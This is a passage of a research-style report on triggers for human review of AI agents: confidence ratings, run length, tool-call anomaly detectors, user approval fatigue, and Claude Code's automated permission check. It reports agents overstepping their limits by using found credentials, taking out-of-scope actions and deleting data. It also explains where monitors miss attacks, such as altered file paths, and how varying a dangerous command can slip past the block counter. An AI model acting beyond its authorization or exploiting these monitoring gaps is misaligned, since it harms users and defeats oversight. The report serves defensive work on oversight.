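Early warnings matter because mistakes are hard to recover from. In Lin and colleagues' household runs, the first error came a fifth to a third of the way through. About six in ten of the runs with an error later regained the lost progress, but only 8% to 10% went on to succeed, because the agents had used too many of their steps on the repair.

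### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

Low confidence can mean that the task is difficult or that the user hasn't said enough. An agent told to "archive the old folders" may be unsure what is in a folder, or may not know how old a folder must be to qualify. An expert can help with a difficult task, but only the user can settle what an unclear request meant.

Matsnev had agents report the two kinds of doubt separately. At each step, the agent rated how incomplete the request was, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details), and then rated its confidence in its next action. If it rated the request's incompleteness 0.5 or higher, it had to ask the user for clarification. Matsnev tested five models on shopping tasks and household chores. Half of the requests had details removed, such as a product's color or the object to be moved.

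Compared with prompting for a single confidence figure, the separate ratings raised the average F1 score from 0.39 to 0.68 on household chores and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping. These scores overstate the improvement because half of the requests were incomplete, so an agent that always asked for clarification would score 0.67. The share of correct decisions is more informative. It rose from 58% to 68% on the chores and from 32% to 49% on shopping, so the method was moderately useful on the chores but no better than chance on shopping.

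The results also varied by model. When GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on the chores, the request was incomplete 94% of the time, but it asked in only 48% of the runs with incomplete requests. On shopping, it asked in about 10% of such runs.

The extra questions may have made the agents slightly worse at their work. Average task success was 28.6% with a single confidence figure and 27.0% with the separate ratings. With about 2,500 runs per method, a difference that small could be chance. But Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do next.

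### Confidence that stays high

A trigger on low confidence misses confident errors, which are common. At the first mistake in each household run, average confidence in the action was 86% for Qwen3.5-9B and 84% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama was probably about as confident on its correct steps. Around 96% of its steps counted as correct, and early in a run its confidence was about 11 points below its accuracy, which puts its usual confidence near 85%.

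Measuring the spread of meaning doesn't help when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, as GPT-4.1 often did on the science questions.

Recalibration doesn't solve the problem either. It adjusts stated confidence to match past accuracy, for instance by turning every "90%" into 70%. When Lin and colleagues did this for Llama's stated chance of success, the calibration error fell from 0.65 to under 0.001. But the recalibrated figure was almost constant at 11%, the average success rate over all the steps they scored. Like the 84% that the agent reports for every folder, it was well calibrated but useless as a signal, with an AUROC of 0.50.

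Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy in the escalation tests averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions, the estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments.

Training can make confidence less informative. A 2022 study by Kadavath and others, cited by Lin and colleagues, found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions but that training on human preferences could make them more overconfident. The models in that study are old, but overconfidence persists. On the Wikipedia questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%), but its calibration error was twice as large.

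The model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned to follow the cost rule made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%, when they removed the accuracy hint. Its arithmetic was still correct. But when the threshold for acting was 75%, nearly all of the made-up figures met it, and the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. In every case, someone reading its output would have seen careful reasoning about costs.

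Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. Bachar and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning inflated confidence and worsened calibration, so they left it out of their main results. In the escalation tests, reasoning without cost information made Qwen3.5-9B more accurate but less likely to escalate.

Researchers are trying to reduce overconfidence through training, for example by penalizing confident errors in tool calls. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a small model trained to imitate a larger one keeps the larger model's calibration over whole runs. This matters to companies that use smaller models to save money.

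### Does variation predict failure better than the level?

Some evidence suggests that changes in an agent's confidence can indicate whether its answer is right. In the web-research tests, final confidence was on average 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run when the answer was right, and 6 points lower when it was wrong. Confidence that fails to rise as the agent finishes is therefore a bad sign. But the final level alone gave an AUROC of 0.85, and none of the averages, maximums and minimums that Li and colleagues tried did better. They did not test a measure of how much confidence varied, so we don't know whether variation would add anything.

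Work on robots points the other way from a trigger on steady confidence. *LM-X* (2026) plots a robot's uncertainty about its own movements as it handles objects with two arms. Failed attempts show repeated spikes, while successful ones stay lower and smoother after the start. The uncertainty rises when the gripper hesitates over an object and falls once it commits. A rule that escalated every run with low, steady uncertainty would mostly interrupt the robot when it was doing well. (The evidence is a set of plotted examples, so it gives no rate of false alarms.)

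*GroundControl* (2026) measures how an agent navigates through a space over a whole run: whether it gets closer to its goal, how often it moves away, how long its detours are and how often it reverses an action. These are promising process signals, and repeated reversals have an obvious equivalent in an agent that edits a file back and forth. Progress is harder to measure in tasks such as sorting folders, where there is usually no distance to a destination.

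No study here directly compares variation in confidence with level of confidence as a trigger for review. The clearest case of suspiciously steady confidence is the fine-tuned model, which gave nearly the same estimate for cases that differed in difficulty. A company could test for this as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did, by giving the agent cases of known difficulty and checking whether it escalates the hard ones more often.

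## Studies of agent logs: long runs and unusual tool use

Step counts predicted failure well in the household tests, but less well in logs of coding agents. Failed runs are usually longer, largely because hard tasks take longer, and there is little evidence that an agent's later steps are riskier than its early ones. Unusual tool use is a weaker signal than one might expect. In the clearest test, a detector that ignored the contents of the tool calls did only somewhat better than guessing.

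### How long runs last

Most runs are far too short to reach a length limit. The median run in Claude Code stayed close to 45 seconds, and Anthropic found that nearly every other percentile below the 99th was stable too. But the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds nearly doubled, to over 45 minutes, by January 2026 and then fell slightly. Anthropic suspects the fall came from a doubling of the user base and from people returning to narrower work tasks after the holidays. At that rate, a developer who starts 50 runs a day would reach a 45-minute limit about once a month.

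Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Each prompt set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) adds up the time each person's agents spent working in a day on Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours, up nearly 88% in two months. The total can exceed 24 hours because several agents work at once. People outside OpenAI used Codex much less.

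Daily totals of agent work limit how often a timer can fire, though they don't show how long any single run lasted. A 30-minute limit would interrupt the median employee at most five times a day, and someone with 71 hours of agent work in a day up to 142 times. At five minutes each, 142 interruptions would take nearly 12 hours to review. The load will probably grow, because people already delegate large tasks. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of users in May 2026 gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour.

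### Constant risk and rising risk

A long run might need human review either because more steps give more chances to fail or because each further step is riskier than the last. These two reasons justify different triggers.

Suppose every step has a 1% chance of going wrong, and one mistake spoils the run. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $0.99^n$, which is 90% for 10 steps and 61% for 50. For 100 steps it is

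$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so nearly two-thirds of 100-step runs fail. But an agent that has made no mistake in 99 steps has a 1% chance of making one on step 100, exactly as it had on step 1. Stopping it there doesn't prevent an especially dangerous step. The stop is useful only because a mistake may already have happened and a person can look for it.

With constant risk, then, a length trigger is a periodic check, and the company can work out how often to make it. Let a check cost $c$, let the chance of a mistake on each step be $h$, and let every step from the mistake until the next check waste $d$. The cheapest interval is roughly

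$$N \approx \sqrt{\frac{2c}{h\,d}}.$$

If a check costs \$5, each step has a 1% risk of a mistake and each wasted step costs \$1, the company should check about every 32 steps. The interval depends on the square root of the risk, so an agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes still needs checks half as often. The formula assumes that the reviewer always finds the mistake and that damage builds up gradually, so it doesn't help with sudden damage, such as an agent deleting a database in nine seconds.

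Rising risk would justify more frequent checks later in a run, but the success rate at a single run length isn't enough to tell whether risk is rising. An agent whose risk of a mistake climbed evenly from 0.5% on the first step to 1.5% on the hundredth would complete 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, as would an agent with a constant 1% risk. At 50 steps, the success rates would be 69% with rising risk and 61% with constant risk.

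One good reason to expect some rise is goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its original task. As a run gets longer, the user's instructions become a smaller part of what the model reads, and many agents also condense their history when it gets too long. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a blog post about the Codex study of the same name, gives sample settings in which the agent summarizes its history at 80,000 tokens. The summary is supposed to cover progress, open issues and next steps. That list omits the user's restrictions, so a rule such as "leave the payroll folder alone" could be lost. The number of times an agent has condensed its history would be easy to record and is possibly a better process signal than the step count, but the log studies don't test it.

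Mistakes may also lead to more mistakes. Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps of a run were correlated, as expected when an agent builds on its own earlier output. If earlier mistakes do lead to later ones, the risk of an error at the next step depends more on what has already gone wrong than on how many steps the agent has taken.

### Failed runs and hard tasks

Studies of coding agents have usually found that failed runs are longer than successful ones. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), RepairAgent, which fixes bugs, averaged 40 steps when it failed and 22 when it succeeded, partly because it is designed to keep trying until it finds a fix or something stops it. Another agent, AutoCodeRover, averaged a similar number of steps whether it failed or succeeded. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three agents on two sets of software problems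 and found that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer.

Agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often, which confounds these comparisons. To separate run length from task difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, used 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 bug fixes. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But the result reversed when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and the unsuccessful ones 39.6.

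Run length by itself seems usable as a review trigger within a company, although Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that nobody should use it alone to detect failure. A company usually has one agent doing many tasks, and in that situation failed runs were longer for all 19 agents. The reversal mostly shows that better agents do more reading and testing. A trigger also doesn't need to identify the cause of a failure. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, take 20 steps and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half are hard, take 80 steps and succeed 40% of the time. Any run still going at step 21 must be a hard one, so its chance of failing is 60%, well above the average of 35%. A trigger at step 21 would therefore send reviewers the runs that are more likely to fail, even though the extra steps don't cause the failures.

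The more serious problem is that real run lengths overlap a lot. The effect sizes that Mehtiyev and Assunção report for individual agents correspond to AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.78, with a median of 0.69. If lengths followed a bell curve, a limit that 5% of successful runs exceeded would catch only about 18% of failed ones. (Real lengths are probably more skewed, so the true figure will differ.)

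Many failures don't use much more computing than other runs. Of the 500 tasks, 55 were not solved by any agent, and these 11% of tasks used only 12.4% of the computing. Twelve of the 55 needed at most ten changed lines in a single file. The best agents found the right file every time but usually fixed a symptom rather than the cause. In one case, a plotting library saved the wrong screen resolution to a file, and the agent edited four files that control the display instead of the code that does the saving. The agents' fixes ran without errors and passed the agents' own tests, so a retry counter would probably not have flagged them either.

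Errors can sometimes distinguish successful runs from failed ones of similar length. On a one-line fix, two agents took 37 and 36 steps. The agent using Claude 4 Sonnet made one clean edit and succeeded, whereas the one using GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors and failed. On another task, two agents each took 32 steps and got stuck in a loop of failed edits. A review trigger based on such loops would have interrupted both runs, even though one agent eventually broke out and found a fix.

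Interrupting the successful agent might still have been worthwhile. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites research showing that many coding runs pass their tests through brittle trial and error. Whether flagging such a run is a false alarm depends on whether the company wants a lasting fix or only a passing test.

Mehtiyev and Assunção propose watching the first ten steps instead. Agents that spent more of those steps editing solved fewer tasks (a rank correlation of −0.78), and agents that read more before their first edit solved more (0.68). But they found that each agent starts much the same way on every task. Claude 3 Opus, for example, always began editing immediately, so a trigger on early editing would have sent all of its runs to review. These measures should therefore help a company choose an agent, but are much less likely to help it decide which of that agent's runs to review.

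Run length in everyday use also depends on the user's expertise. In Anthropic's data, an expert's prompt led to about 12 actions and a novice's to about five. Novices' sessions reached verified success, meaning success with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. A single step limit would interrupt experts most often, although their sessions tend to go better.

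### Longer tasks and time without a human

Other studies measure the length of the task instead of the run. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation group METR, defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need and estimates the length at which an agent would succeed half the time. This time horizon can differ greatly from the time the agent spends working, so a five-hour horizon doesn't justify a five-hour limit on runs.

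Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. Anthropic (2026) studied how people used Claude in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, success on the API fell from about 60% for tasks under one hour to 50% at 3.5 hours and 45% for tasks over five hours. If 60% of one-hour tasks succeeded and every further hour carried the same risk of failure, only about 8% of five-hour tasks would succeed.

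The figures fit better with a large chance of failure at any task length, plus a small added risk for each hour. A fixed 38% and about 6% per hour roughly reproduce all three figures. They show no sign that later work is riskier, and most failures seem to have little to do with length. This evidence is inconclusive, because long and short tasks are different kinds of work. A proper test would run one agent many times on the same tasks and compare its early and late error rates, counting only runs that had gone well up to that point.

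The same data provide some of the better evidence that human contact helps during long work. Anthropic estimated that Claude's success rate would fall to 50% for tasks of about 19 hours in Claude.ai conversations, compared with 3.5 hours on the API. The researchers attribute the gap to users correcting Claude along the way. This is plausible, but people may also bring different tasks to a chat, and an estimate for tasks that long depends heavily on the curve the researchers fitted.

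If people help by correcting mistakes, a review triggered by run length may come too late. In household-task runs that used all 50 steps, the first error typically came around step 10 to 17, so a trigger at step 40 would leave little time to correct it.

### Limits on time, steps, cost and retries

A time limit is the easiest trigger to explain, but elapsed time is a poor measure of how much work an agent has done. Anthropic points out that a faster model can do the same task in a shorter run, and that an agent can hand parts of its work to subagents running in parallel. Anthropic also sells a mode in which the same model produces output 2.5 times as fast. In that mode, a 30-minute limit would allow up to 2.5 times as much output before anyone looked at it. Time spent waiting for a slow test also counts toward the limit.

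A step count doesn't depend on how fast the agent runs. OpenHands, one of the coding agents in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, has a limit of 100 steps, and some of its failed runs reached it. But steps vary in size, since reading one file and running a script that renames 10,000 files each count as one step.

A cost limit also counts the work of subagents if they draw on the same budget. Vaughan calls a token budget "critical" for eight-hour tasks, because a runaway agent could otherwise use up the whole allowance. Cost rises faster than the number of steps because the model normally rereads its history at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent processes about 1.3 million tokens in 50 steps and 5 million in 100. A cost limit therefore becomes stricter as a run goes on, which makes sense only if risk rises too. Condensing the history and discounts for repeated text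 both weaken this effect.

Unlike step and cost limits, a retry limit counts failures. Claude Code has a similar rule, which stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. A retry limit could have stopped the GPT-4 run long before its 28th syntax error. But someone has to define what counts as the same attempt, because an agent that changes one word of a command each time may never repeat a call exactly. It probably makes sense to use a retry limit as the alarm and a step or cost limit as a periodic check on runs that produce no errors.

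### How a detector learns normal tool use

The idea of learning a program's normal behavior comes from computer security. Forrest and colleagues (1996) recorded short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system, while Unix programs ran normally. They then checked later runs for sequences not in that record. Detectors for AI agents do much the same with tool calls.

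Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. Suppose a simple detector has learned from two of its past runs:

- look up symptoms → analyze description → orthopedics → psychiatry
- look up symptoms → analyze description → psychiatry → orthopedics

The detector stores the five different pairs of neighboring calls. In a new run, the agent's calls are orthopedics → look up symptoms → analyze description → psychiatry. Only one of the three pairs, "orthopedics → look up symptoms", is new, so the run scores one-third. The company decides what score should trigger a review. *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring groups of agents, leaves that choice to the user.

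Longer sequences of calls can reveal subtler departures, but they need much more data. An agent with 34 tools has 1,156 possible pairs of calls and about 1.5 billion possible sequences of six. Most never occur, but an agent can reach the same result in many ways, and no practical log will contain all of them.

TraceAegis reduces this problem by using past runs to sort tools into levels. In the clinic, looking up symptoms is on the first level, analyzing the description is on the second, and the departments are on the third. An agent can visit two departments in either order, but it can't choose a department before looking up the symptoms. TraceAegis also checks whether the calls make sense together, which would catch an agent that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic. The order check uses a process signal, and the second check uses a content signal.

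With both checks, TraceAegis had F1 scores of 0.93 in the clinic scenario and 0.96 in a corporate purchasing scenario. Each scenario had 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones, a far higher share of abnormal runs than most companies will see. If the clinic test kept that mix, and precision and recall were both 93%, TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 1.6% of normal runs. At the same error rates, if one run in a thousand were abnormal, only about 5% of the alarms would be real. Liu and colleagues also report that TraceAegis detected attacks by a technology company's own security testers. This is encouraging, but artificial attacks can't be used to measure how often normal work triggers an alarm.

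### Detectors with and without content

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares two versions of an attack detector, one using process signals and the other using content. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered tool inputs, outputs or both. The process version uses each tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from its inputs that doesn't convey their meaning. The content version uses embeddings of the inputs and responses.

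The process version had an AUROC of 0.64 and the content version 0.92. The attackers mostly changed the contents of the calls and kept their order, so the process features gave little sign of an attack. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the process version would catch about 13% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. A company with 1,000 sessions a day, one of them under attack, would get about 50 false alarms a day and catch an attack about once every eight days.

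Adding content helps a lot, but the alarms don't go away. Zavrak's best detector by AUROC on RAS-Eval applied XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to the content features. It did much worse on ATBench, a set of 999 shorter sessions with subtler attacks. *StepShield* (2026), a test of when to intervene on rogue agents, compares a language model that judges an agent's behavior with a detector that matches fixed patterns. The last column of the table gives the false alarms per day if 999 of 1,000 daily runs are harmless:

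| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, XGBoost on RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 71 |
| Zavrak, XGBoost on ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% | 274 |
| *StepShield*, language-model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 56 |
| *StepShield*, fixed patterns | 86% | 78% | 779 |

*StepShield* reports a precision of 60% for the language-model judge, assuming that 8.1% of runs are rogue. If only one run in a thousand were rogue, precision would fall to 1.7%.

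Zavrak's results on RAS-Eval may also be too favorable. Eight models produced the normal sessions, but only one produced the attacked sessions. Zavrak checked that the process features couldn't identify that model, but the content features might still reflect its writing style. If so, the detector partly learned to spot the model rather than the attack. Detection also varied widely by kind of attack, which the score doesn't show. In one test run, a neural network with content features caught 87% of attacks that changed both inputs and outputs, but only 37% of those that changed an input alone. Swapping one file path for another, for example, leaves the order of calls intact and hardly changes the text.

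These detectors also need the complete session to score it, so they can add a finished run to a review queue but can't pause an agent before its next call.

Process features might do better on ordinary faults, because an agent that is stuck or confused often changes its pattern of calls. Zavrak cites an earlier detector of silent failures that used 16 features of a whole run. Its reported detection rate was up to 98%, but Zavrak gives no false-positive rate. That omission matters because another detector that Zavrak cites, trained on 35,000 synthetic runs, flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

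### New tasks and outdated baselines

Zavrak's process detector had an AUROC of 0.90 when training and test sessions could come from the same tasks, but 0.64 when the test used only new tasks. The content version fell less, from 0.99 to 0.89. Different tasks need different tools, so the process detector had largely learned to recognize tasks. A buyer who tests a process detector only on familiar tasks can therefore greatly overestimate how well it will work on a new project.

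A detector of unusual behavior can also flag legitimate work simply because it is new. If 5% of a company's sessions involve a new kind of task and the detector flags all of them, its false-positive rate is about 5% even if it never flags familiar work by mistake. The 999 sessions in ATBench use 2,084 different tools, and the typical session makes only two or three calls, so most tools can't appear often. A rule that escalated every unfamiliar tool would stop a large share of ATBench's safe sessions.

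The work people give agents also changes quickly. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of active Codex users who invoked a skill, a reusable set of instructions for a workflow, rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between March 1 and June 11, 2026. Compared with a baseline from the start of either period, much ordinary work would probably have looked suspicious by the end.

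Replacing the model can change the pattern even when the work stays the same. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, an agent using Claude 3 Opus edited immediately, whereas one using Claude Opus 4.5 took about nine steps before its first edit. If a company switched from the first to the second, nearly every new run could look abnormal compared with earlier ones. The instructions around the model can also change the pattern. With the same model, one framework produced more scripts to reproduce bugs and another produced more searches.

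Retraining takes people's time because someone has to check the examples. On RAS-Eval, Zavrak's neural network reached an AUROC of 0.80 with a tenth of the labels and 0.94 with all of them. A tenth of that dataset is about 440 sessions, or 37 hours of reading at five minutes each. But about 380 of those sessions are attacks. If one real session in a thousand is an attack, a company would have to read about 380,000 sessions to find that many, so in practice it would have to stage attacks.

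Learning what is normal from unlabelled logs didn't work well here. Zavrak trained a version on normal sessions alone, then fine-tuned it with labels. With process features, its AUROC was 0.51, about chance. With content features and a tenth of the labels, it reached 0.69, lower than without the first stage.

TraceAegis can learn from normal runs, and each new run adds to the set of permitted relationships between tools. By design, new data never remove a relationship. This suits an agent whose work is expanding, but a pattern stays permitted even after the company retires the tool, as do patterns from a faulty run that a reviewer accepts by mistake. Someone has to rebuild the baseline from time to time, and each rebuild brings back false alarms on rare but legitimate work missing from the newer logs.

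The easiest way to limit these alarms is probably to review each new pattern once. If 70 sessions in a day use the same new reporting tool, a reviewer can check a few of them and approve the pattern for all 70. With fewer alarms, the company is less likely to mute the rule altogether, as security teams often do with noisy rules. The approval should cover only that tool in that kind of task, because approving it everywhere would also hide the cases where its use is a real warning.

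## Coding agents in use: how people handle approval requests

An escalation is useful only if the person who receives it decides well, and there is a lot of evidence from coding agents about how well people decide. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for approval before running most commands. In an experiment by Anthropic, people approved about six in seven of the dangerous commands they saw in such prompts. Anthropic has since given most of these decisions to an automated check, which returns control to the user after blocking the agent several times.

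### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

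The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts give the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed (middle column), the testers blocked six, or 5%. They would have blocked about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the check's. Using these testers as a backup to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

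The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell over a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

### Limits of the experiment

The testers had little reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own code and refusing a command probably slowed down paid work. A developer with a real database might review commands more carefully, though higher stakes don't reliably have that effect. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, those working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others.

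Planting only one prompt in each session kept the testers from guessing the purpose, and with over a thousand testers, the 13.6% block rate is accurate to about two percentage points. But the rate could mean that about one tester in seven is careful and would block nearly everything, or that every tester blocks about one dangerous command in seven, and one prompt per tester isn't enough to tell which. Choosing reviewers more carefully would help a company only in the first case.

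The decline over a session is also ambiguous. Fatigue could explain it, but testers who approve without reading get through more prompts, so they may make up a larger share of those who have answered 50. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

Anthropic was testing its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The experiment did not measure false alarms, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. A "clearly dangerous" command inserted into an unrelated task is also probably among the easier things for an automated check to catch. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that reuses Anthropic's title, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people out. But he points to the 11% that the check missed and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety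 claims.

People did much better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people who don't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a \$25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the seven and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. The prompts were in plain language, there were only 18, and more than a third should have been refused. Any of these differences could explain why 60% is so far above 13.6%.

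A second group in Yan's experiment provides a fair test of whether fewer prompts make people more careful. A model filtered the actions, allowing eight of the necessary ones and sending the remaining ten actions to the participant, including all seven bad ones. The filter didn't make these participants more careful, and they blocked only 54% of the bad actions. Even the full eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, though, so a good filter could still help over a working day.

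A third group set standing rules in advance and chose to have the assistant ask for approval in 81% of them. When it asked, they still approved two-thirds of the bad actions. Yan recruited some of this group later, so comparisons with the other groups are less reliable.

### Approvals, allow-rules and rejected plans

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and nothing else approves 99.9%. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention.

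The survey by Wu and colleagues also points to inattention. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was similar (61%) among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and adjusting for how much they used agents didn't remove the gap. These results are self-reported, and the sample isn't representative. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a permission system shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

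Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% allow any command that starts with an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with OpenAI's Codex, where a sizable minority of the company's own users allowed every command beginning with "python".

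*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show the commands inside the script, which may cause the damage.

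Plans get a very different reception. Claude Code can research a task first and present a plan before editing anything, and users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. It is tempting to conclude that people pay attention when requests are rare and important. That may be partly right, but several other explanations fit:

- A plan is easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts plans and displays of file changes as the most informative approval requests and a raw one-line command as the least.
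- Rejecting a plan can mean asking for a better one. In Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, the option is "No, keep planning", and the user then says what to change.
- A plan contains more to object to. If a plan consists of 16 decisions and users object to each as often as they reject a single command, they will object to something in 39% of plans.
- People who ask for a plan may be more careful, or may have harder tasks.

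None of this shows that people catch *dangerous* steps in plans. Testing that would require planting some and counting how many reviewers catch. The plan figure is still a reason to give reviewers something they can read and dispute, which a flag such as "fortieth retry" doesn't provide.

### The automated check

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a content check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an early version worked. The agent could read files and edit them inside the project freely. For most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, a second language model judged whether the user had authorized the action. It read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, which might have talked it into a bad decision. The check had two stages:

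1. A fast filter answered only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter said to block, the model examined the same material again and reasoned before deciding. The action was blocked only if this stage agreed.

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
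| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. Both stages must agree to block an action, so this is an "and" rule, which as usual gives fewer false alarms but more misses. That tradeoff seems good here because, if one in a thousand checked actions needs blocking, about 1% of the first stage's blocks are justified, compared with 17% for both stages together.

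The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change isn't permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

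An independent test found much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions (54%) that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, and blocked 19 of 52 legitimate ones. The checks in Codex and Qwen Code missed 93% and 80% of the unauthorized actions.

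The test was partly unfair to the checks because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs, such as a rule that users may delete only their own files. The 37% false-positive rate is harder to excuse, although the tasks, unlike most ordinary work, consisted of risky-looking operations. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to the request stating the limits and rechecked the same actions, Claude Code's check missed 8% and wrongly blocked 2%. When the agents themselves received that sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs, so for this kind of mistake a clearer request helped more than any of the checks.

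### The repeated-block trigger

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This counter adds a process trigger to the content check, and it counts every block the same, however serious the action.

The counter is what makes the false positives tolerable. Suppose 200 harmless actions reach the check in one session. With a 0.4% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false block is

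$$1 - 0.996^{200} \approx 55\%.$$

If every block stopped the run, more than half of such sessions would include a needless interruption. With the counter, a single false block leads to one retry. If false blocks were independent of each other, three in a row would occur in about one such session in 80,000.

False blocks are unlikely to be independent, because the agent usually continues with the same task. If one false block raises the chance that the next action is also blocked to 30%, three in a row will occur in about 7% of these sessions. But these escalations can be worthwhile even when nothing dangerous has happened. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the check lacks context about the company's systems, which a person can supply.

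The counter misses any dangerous command that the check misses. If an overeager agent keeps trying variations of one dangerous command, and the check has a 17% chance of missing each, the chance of three blocks in a row is $0.83^3$, or 57%. In the other 43% of cases, a dangerous command runs before the counter reaches three. After a single dangerous attempt, the user gets a notification, but the run doesn't pause.

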